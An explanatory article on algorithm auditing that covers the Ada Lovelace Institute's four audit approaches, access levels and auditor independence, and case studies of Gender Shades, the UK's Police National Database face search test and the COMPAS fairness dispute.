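# Internal and external audits of algorithmic systems

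## Algorithm audits and the Ada Lovelace Institute's four approaches

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against stated expectations, so that others can hold its makers or users to account. The system may score loan applicants, rank job candidates or choose what people see online. The expectations may concern accuracy, equal treatment, legality or safety. Researchers, journalists, regulators, consultancies and companies' own staff all carry out audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that people now use "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

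*Examining the Black Box* (2020) is one attempt to sort out the vocabulary. It was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of data and AI, and DataKind UK, a charity that lends volunteer data scientists to social organisations. Policymakers were then calling for "algorithm audits" and "algorithmic impact assessments", often with little detail about either. The two organisations found that each phrase covered two different practices. "Algorithm audit" could mean a bias audit or a regulatory inspection, and "algorithmic impact assessment" could mean a risk assessment before launch or an evaluation of effects afterwards.

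### The parts of an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. An audit under this definition needs a system, an expectation, evidence and an audience that can act on the result.

An early case has all of these. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts it in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). American Airlines developed SABRE, a system that travel agents used to search for and book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from the search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". American's president had replied, in effect, that of course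 the system favoured American, since that was why the company had built it. The airline did not dispute the evidence, but it rejected the expectation that the system should treat airlines equally. The rivals' data mattered because a regulator could impose that expectation.

Birhane and colleagues are strict about what counts as a target. Their survey of the academic literature excluded studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained for the purpose, because no one is accountable for a system that nobody uses. They do accept a stand-in when a product is closed, as in an audit of the commercial product Proctorio that examined its underlying open-source software. They are less strict about the expectation, which can be a numerical threshold or a vague list of principles. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which its audience,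 whether a regulator, a court or the public, must then understand and use.

Engineers routinely test software to see whether it works, and fix it if it doesn't, without auditing it. Birhane and colleagues count a check by a company's own employees as an audit only if those employees, or the process they follow, are separate from the engineering. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". Measuring an error rate can therefore be part of a test or an audit, depending on who measures it and whether anyone will be held accountable for it.

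Certification is narrower. A certifier declares that a system meets a published standard, so a standard has to exist first. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, concluded in 2022 that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. Its *Auditing algorithms* raises the possibility that regulators could approve outside auditors to certify systems. The European Union has gone further. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to show that the system conforms to the Act and attach a CE label before selling it. In some cases, a state-designated "notified body" will check conformity. Most auditing is far from certification. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about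 audits that look beyond a single model to the system around it. Only two (3.4%) had a standard or certificate among their outputs.

### Two meanings of "audit"

The Institute attributes much of the confusion over the word "audit" to two older uses. Computer scientists took their use from social science. Vecchione and colleagues write that in the 1940s and 1950s, when statutes gave civil rights little protection, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people went looking for homes and recorded how sellers and landlords treated them. Researchers later moved to written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four systematically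 varied résumés to each employer. Because the researcher decides how the applicants differ, a gap in the replies points to the characteristic that varied.

This control limits the audit to what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process. They cite an analysis of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, although substantial further discrimination happens after that.

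The other meaning of "audit" comes from accounting, where an auditor reviews all of a company's books and the company must hand them over. The Institute gives the two practices separate names. A bias audit tests one specific hypothesis about a system, such as whether it rejects more women than men with the same record. A regulatory inspection examines the entire system, and the organisation around it, against rules or norms.

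Definitions of an audit still differ, despite the Institute's attempt to settle the question. Metaxa describes AI audits as typically conducted from outside the company, without its consent or cooperation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term for work in which the auditor has formal access and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. Those requirements are reasonable if investors or customers will rely on the result, but they would exclude the rival airlines that caught SABRE's bias.

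### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, staff of the organisation that builds or uses the system examine it. In a commissioned audit, the organisation chooses and pays an outside party to do so. In an independent audit, the outside party is neither chosen nor paid by the organisation. "External audit" covers both commissioned and independent audits, so the term alone does not show who paid. Usage also varies between papers. If a bank hires a consultancy to examine its model, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor, Birhane and colleagues call it "internal", and *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls it "second-party".

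The case for internal audits rests on access and timing. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that employees can examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies guard as trade secrets. Employees can also act before launch and may persuade the company to abandon a product, whereas outsiders usually arrive after the system has affected people. However, Verma and colleagues report that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as credible. Commissioned auditors have a milder credibility problem, because they depend on clients' fees and so have a reason to please them.

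Auditors can have different degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, as any chatbot user can. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the system itself, for instance its code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to examine every component as well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how developers made the system and how people use it, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

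Independent auditors often have only black-box access to a system, but an independent regulator with legal powers can demand the code, and a company's own team may examine only the outputs.

### Quality and societal impact

Auditors assess whether a system works reliably and whether it causes harm, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Raji and colleagues use the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

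An algorithm's quality depends first on its accuracy, or how often its outputs are right. It also depends on validity (whether the system measures what its makers say it measures), robustness (whether it keeps working when the inputs or the surroundings change) and documentation good enough for someone else to check the work. Societal impact means who gains from the system, who loses, and how much. A lender's model might predict very accurately which poor households will keep up the payments on an expensive loan. If the lender uses it to sell them loans that leave them worse off, the accuracy figures won't show the harm.

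Auditors tend to focus on quality, probably because it is easier to measure. Of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 69% assessed technical performance, 48% assessed robustness and 31% assessed fairness. Many also treated accuracy figures for the model alone as if they applied to the whole system. The documents were chosen because they looked beyond the model, so the imbalance may well be larger elsewhere.

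### One loan model, four approaches

The Institute's four approaches differ in who does the work, when, and with what access. Each also descends from an older practice.

| Approach | Who usually does it | When | Access | Older practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | After launch | Usually black-box | Social-science audit studies |
| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | After launch, possibly continuing | Inside access, through legal powers or cooperation | Financial and other regulatory audits |
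| Algorithmic risk assessment | Those who build or commission the system | Before launch, preferably with later updates | Non-public details of the system | Environmental and data protection impact assessments |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After launch | Often some data on the people affected | Policy impact assessments |

A bank might use a model trained on its past loans to score mortgage applicants on how likely they are to repay. It would offer mortgages to high scorers, refuse low scorers, and have a loan officer decide the cases in between.

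**Bias audit.** A researcher with no connection to the bank could write a program that submits 1,000 pairs of applications to its public eligibility checker. The applications in each pair have the same income, debts and repayment history and differ only in the applicant's sex. If the checker accepts 62% of the men and 55% of the women, the researcher has good evidence that the model treats otherwise identical people differently. The Institute describes other ways to collect such evidence, including fake user accounts ("sock puppets") and volunteers who share what a system shows them. The bank could also run the test itself or pay someone to do it.

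Even if the test found no difference, the model could still disadvantage women. If it marks down part-time workers, and more women than men work part-time, matched pairs would not reveal the effect, because both applicants in a pair have the same job. The test also doesn't cover age or ethnicity, or what loan officers do with the cases in the middle. The Institute notes more generally that a system that passes an audit for gender may still discriminate in other ways.

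**Regulatory inspection.** A regulator could demand the training data, read the bank's records and interview its loan officers. It might discover that the officers approve existing customers far more readily than newcomers with the same score, which no one could learn from the eligibility checker. The DRCF uses the example of a mortgage decision to explain that regulators care about the whole process behind it, including the algorithm, human review and the surrounding safeguards.

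Such an inspection can establish whether the bank complies with equality or data protection law, but it is less helpful with harms that no rule forbids. It also requires powers and skills that many regulators lacked in 2020. At that time, the Institute found few examples of these inspections and no developed method for them. Its main example was draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The Institute later described six technical methods for inspecting online platforms.

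**Algorithmic risk assessment.** Canada requires federal departments to assess their automated decision systems with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Officials state, for example, whether a decision is reversible and whether the system uses personal information. They earn mitigation points for steps such as consulting outsiders or giving people a way to challenge a decision. If they earn at least 62 mitigation points (80%), they deduct 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels: up to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

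At the threshold, one mitigation point can change a project's impact level. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". With 61, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. The level determines what the department must do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how far humans must take part in decisions.

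Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final version. Outsiders can examine the published forms, but these are the departments' own accounts of themselves. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance model, for instance, lists planned random manual spot checks among the safeguards, but readers have to take their effectiveness on trust. Officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which is cautious on a mitigation question but makes a system look safer on a risk question. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, has warned more generally that people can misread such scores and so create new risks.

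If the bank's staff worked through similar questions before launch, they might realise that a family can lose a house over a wrong refusal and that applicants have no way to appeal. They could add an appeal while the design was still easy to change. But they could not report any measured effects, because the model would not yet have refused anybody.

**Algorithmic impact evaluation.** Two years after launch, economists could estimate what the model had changed. Suppose half the bank's branches adopted it at once and the others kept their old procedure. If approvals rose from 50% to 56% in the branches with the model and from 50% to 54% in the others, the model's estimated effect is two percentage points, assuming approvals would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. The economists could estimate the effect on defaults, or on particular groups of borrowers, in the same way. The Institute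 warns that private companies often lack good evidence about the population from before a system was introduced, and these estimates depend on such data.

An evaluation like this comes closest to measuring societal impact, but it happens late and does not show which part of the model caused the change. The economists would also not know how many refused applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. The evaluation does not oblige anyone to act, either. The Institute notes that Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then took steps that contradicted the recommendations.

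## Gender Shades, an outside test of face analysis software

Gender Shades was a bias audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini began it in 2016 as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after her own struggles with face detection systems, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group she founded. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) then reported error rates for three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. No company commissioned the audit, so it counts as independent, although Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared. The two researchers had only black-box access to the services.

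The services sorted faces into categories. This is a different task from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, and results on one task do not automatically apply to the other.

### A new set of photographs

To measure an error rate for each group, an auditor needs enough correctly labelled photographs of people in that group. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing collections. In IJB-A, which the US government had released in 2015 as a geographically diverse set, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin. In Adience, a collection made for testing gender and age classifiers, 86.2% did. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so an error rate for them would have been based on about 22 people.

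They therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites offer their photographs under permissive licences. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held a large share of the parliamentary seats and because most people in the three African countries have darker skin than most people in the three Nordic ones.

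Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people within one category can have very different skin. Skin tone also directly affects photographs, since manufacturers tend to calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin. Three annotators, including both researchers, assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist then decided the final label. Types I to III counted as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", a coarse split that makes a labelling error of one step less likely to matter. For gender, the annotators relied on the person's name, title and appearance.

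### Four error rates instead of one

In April and May 2017 the researchers submitted the portraits to each company's application programming interface (API), which lets software developers send in an image and get back a label. Each service returned "male" or "female", and only IBM's added a confidence score. None of the companies' documentation included accuracy figures for an existing gender benchmark. The error rates below are the percentages of faces that each service labelled wrongly.

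| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column would have thought that IBM's service was right about 88% of the time. In fact it mislabelled roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The overall figure is an average of the four subgroup rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

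0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

The weights come from the test set, so the choice of photographs can change the score while the software stays the same. IJB-A was 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. If IBM's four error rates had held there, its overall error would have been:

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1

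Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone also hides large differences between subgroups. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, but its error rate for lighter women was only 6.0%, and it did marginally better on darker men than on lighter ones. Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors made by each of the three services.

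Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone to test whether poor photographs could explain the pattern. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than those from Europe, but the South African ones were consistent in quality and included people of both skin types. Darker women again had the highest error rates, from 23.8% at Microsoft to 36.0% at Face++, and everyone Microsoft misclassified in this subset was a darker woman. Image quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the subset contained only about 27 lighter women. The check does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

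### The second test and the effect of naming

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed. *The New York Times* published the names in an article on 9 February 2018. On 21 August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three services again. They also tested two services that the first audit had left out, from Amazon and the smaller company Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported large improvements at all three companies named in 2018. The table gives error rates in per cent.

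| Service | In the first audit? | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

Overall error fell by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM's gap was still 16.7 points. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter men, and their results for darker women resembled those of the other three companies a year earlier.

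There is good evidence that Gender Shades influenced IBM and Microsoft. Their software improved after the audit, with the largest gains for the group the audit had focused on, and both companies mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. This does not establish that naming a company generally makes it improve.

The evidence about the effect of naming in particular is weaker. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so this comparison, unlike the earlier one between bank branches, has no starting figure for one side. The two companies may have improved just as fast from a worse start. They were also the only comparison companies, and both were unusual. Raji and Buolamwini included Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it already knew of the findings, and Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police. The named companies also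 received their results privately before the public did, and IBM had updated results ready for Buolamwini to present when the study came out. The private warning, the prospect of publicity and the publicity itself could each have had an effect, and the study's design doesn't allow them to be separated.

### Objections to the audit

**Binary labels.** Sorting everyone into "male" and "female" leaves out many transgender and non-binary people, and the annotators recorded how others would perceive a person, not how that person identified. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the labels were reductive but used them because the companies did. The companies did not explain whether they meant gender identity or biological sex. This is a fair defence of an audit that tests the products using the companies' own categories, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody should sell software that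 infers gender from a face.

The benchmark was narrow. Its portraits showed cooperative adults facing the camera in decent light, from six countries, none in Asia or the Americas. The researchers replied that these photographs were easy to analyze and that error rates would probably be higher on ordinary ones. Their reply addresses image quality but not the limited range of people. A company could also rebuild the collection from the paper's description and tune its software to those faces. If that happened, part of the improvement in 2018 would not extend to other people.

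Gender Shades was also limited to one task, gender classification. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When they checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The problem therefore extended beyond gender classification, and better gender labels did not show that a company had fixed its face recognition. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) that group differences were still present in NIST's tests in September 2026.

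IBM ran its own version of the test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, and they had counted every answer. Both figures can be correct. A developer who accepted every label would get the higher error rate. One who applied IBM's cut-off would get fewer wrong labels but more faces with no usable label. Darker women would probably be over-represented among those faces, since IBM's confidence scores in 2017 were lowest for them. Raji and Buolamwini accepted that future audits should take confidence cut-offs into account.

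Subgroup error rates bear on only part of the disagreement over face analysis, because some critics do not want the software to work better. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him. More accurate software would make such arrests rarer, but it would also make surveillance more effective. In their revised account, *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (2022), Raji and Buolamwini agreed that smaller accuracy gaps do not reduce the threat to privacy or the scope for abuse. Closing the gaps can also cause harm. After the audit, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Amazon took the opposite view from the critics in its reply to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that people would be worse off if society banned technologies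 because some might abuse them.

### What became of the products

During the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the US had a federal law governing it. Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped distributing the test photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them, and released the services' original answers instead. Outsiders can therefore recheck the 2018 calculations but cannot easily test new software on the same faces.

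### A test of police face search in Britain

Recent tests have moved from software that guesses gender to software that identifies people. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of one such test. An officer uploads an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. It then lists the closest matches with similarity scores above a threshold.

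The Home Office, which provides the database, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software. In the terms used here, this was a commissioned audit, although the department describes it as independent testing. The commission gave the testers material no outsider could have obtained, including about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by gender across Asian, Black and white people. They also photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and recorded each volunteer's self-reported ethnicity and gender.

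The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the test database. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them. It also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, where any match would be false. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results at several thresholds, all in per cent:

| Threshold | Correct match found | False positive rate, all | Black women | White men |
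|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 8.4 |

As in 2018, the worst result was not visible in the average. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men, 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men. The exact rate for Black women is uncertain because it is based on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the difference from Black men was statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed more true matches, and did so unevenly. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. Equalizing false positive rates therefore did not equalize the share of volunteers found in each group, and the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, involves the same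 conflict between measures.

The Home Office said that the software found the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. The laboratory's figures imply that this setting was a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences were large. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police had known of the bias for over a year and had successfully opposed a measure to address it, after complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

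A false match can harm someone in the custody database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the uploaded image. Most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the image, so who is harmed depends partly on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when the laboratory ran an equal number of searches for every group, and 9% when it weighted the searches to resemble national arrest figures. Even if the software were equally accurate for every group, the distribution of false matches would still depend on police practice.

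Cognitec responded, in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions were more accurate and less biased. This does not excuse the version that police were using, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the company's other products. Results also differ between companies. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes a laboratory test of another company's live face recognition that found no statistically significant bias at the three thresholds examined.

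The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and said that, in the meantime, trained staff checked every match and treated it as a lead, not as evidence. The laboratory had not tested whether those checks worked. The police inspectorate then examined them in what the Ada Lovelace Institute would call a regulatory inspection. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that matches were not evidence, and that some acted on them without enough further enquiry. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced government plans for new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

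## COMPAS and the dispute over which errors count

Predictions of crime are harder to check than the labels produced by face analysis software. An auditor can compare a label with the person in the photograph, but has to wait to see what people do after a prediction, and even then usually learns only whether the police arrested them. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a widely used score that predicts whether people will commit crimes. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disagreed, and both sides had sound figures to support their positions.

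### How courts use the score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates a person's risk of reoffending and identifies needs such as housing or drug treatment. Its core scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Angwin and colleagues found questions about friends' drug use and whether a parent had gone to prison, but none about race. Each risk scale runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score shows where the person ranks in a reference group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime.

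Broward County, Florida, uses the COMPAS score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges see it before sentencing. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer there had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge said Zilly's risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison instead.

Eric Loomis, another Wisconsin defendant, challenged the practice. His judge had ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's record and the COMPAS scores, although the report containing the scores included a warning against using them to decide whether someone goes to prison. Loomis argued that no one could test a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than an individual, and that it improperly took gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin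 Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges could consider the score, within limits, and that other factors had independently supported Loomis's sentence.

According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the court also reasoned that Loomis could verify the questionnaire answers and the criminal record used to calculate his score. A defendant can catch a wrong input that way, but cannot find out how often the formula is wrong about similar people, because that requires data on thousands of defendants.

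### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica audited COMPAS independently, with less than black-box access. Its reporters worked from scores that COMPAS had already produced, and Northpointe told them which kinds of factors the formula used but not how it calculated the scores.

Florida's open-records law made up for some of this. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a request to the Broward County sheriff that yielded the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

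ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them again within two years, the period Northpointe's own guide uses. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because the guide says they attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. The final comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and its results are given as percentages.

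| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: new arrest within two years | 51.4 | 39.4 |
| False positive rate: medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate: low score, among those with a new arrest | 28.0 | 47.7 |
| Positive predictive value: new arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63.0 | 59.1 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score. Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that the odds of such a score in this group were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72, so criminal records explain only part of the gap.

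The audit covered scores, not judges' decisions, so it cannot show how many of the 805 people went to jail because of COMPAS, or whether judges would have made fewer mistakes without the score.

### The vendor's reply

Northpointe looked at the last row of the table. A judge who sees a medium or high score wants to know how likely a new arrest is, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. The company said that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race, as quoted in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

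This reply combines two properties. A score has *predictive parity* if people above a chosen cut-off reoffend at the same rate in each group. It is *calibrated* if, at every individual score, people reoffend at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score can still lack predictive parity if most high scorers in one group score 8 and most in the other score 10. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used. Anthony Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, criminal justice researchers who did not work for Northpointe, also found it calibrated and called ProPublica's conclusion erroneous.

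Some critics objected that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores as predictions of reoffending. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates increased.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false negative rate or the false positive rate, which depends only on people with no new arrest. It does change the predictive values, so the mistake affects the vendor's preferred measure more than ProPublica's.

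### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends (in these data, has a new arrest).
- **PPV** is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
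- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 must make up 60% of everyone flagged, the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40.

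In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The tool correctly flags 240 of the 400 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not, so the false positive rate is 0.27. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend are 50% more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

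The base rates in Broward County were 51% and 39%, so neither COMPAS nor any other imperfect tool could have had both equal predictive values and equal error rates of both kinds. Removing questions that correlate with race would not avoid the conflict.

A designer can still choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that keeping the predictive values equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%, so the tool would miss most Black reoffenders. Courts could instead use a different cut-off for each group, which would narrow the gap between the groups in both error rates with a smaller loss of accuracy. But then a Black and a white defendant with the same score could receive different treatment because of their race, which would be hard to defend in a US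 court.

### Which measure should an auditor choose?

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses COMPAS to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified the criteria. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend it before reporting that a tool is fair or biased. Ideally, the auditor does this before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick the measure that gives the answer they prefer.

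The case for comparing error rates is strongest when a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone flagged gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average sentence then differs between the groups by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts (12 × 0.214), even though the score was calibrated. If a high score leads to drug treatment or job training instead, the more serious mistake may be to miss someone who needs help.

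However, a group's false positive rate can change even if the tool treats everyone in it as before. In the first group above, the tool wrongly flagged 200 of 500 non-reoffenders. If the police began arresting people for trivial offences, adding 300 low-scoring non-reoffenders to the group, the rate would drop from 40% to 25%, although the same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged. A gap in error rates therefore does not by itself show that a tool treats similar people differently.

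Calibration is a more direct test of that question, and a tool can fail it. In Broward County, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's. ProPublica noted that Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. The gap also complicates Loomis's objection to the use of gender, because a score that ignores gender can be less accurate for women.

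Yet a calibrated score can still be a poor measure of individual risk. If a vendor scored people solely by the arrest rate in their neighbourhood, the scores might be calibrated by race while overstating the risk of every law-abiding resident of a high-crime area.

ProPublica's figures are good evidence that false alarms harmed Black defendants more than white defendants, but weaker evidence that COMPAS rated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who posed the same risk. The word "biased" can mean either claim, and the vendor's reply answers only the second.

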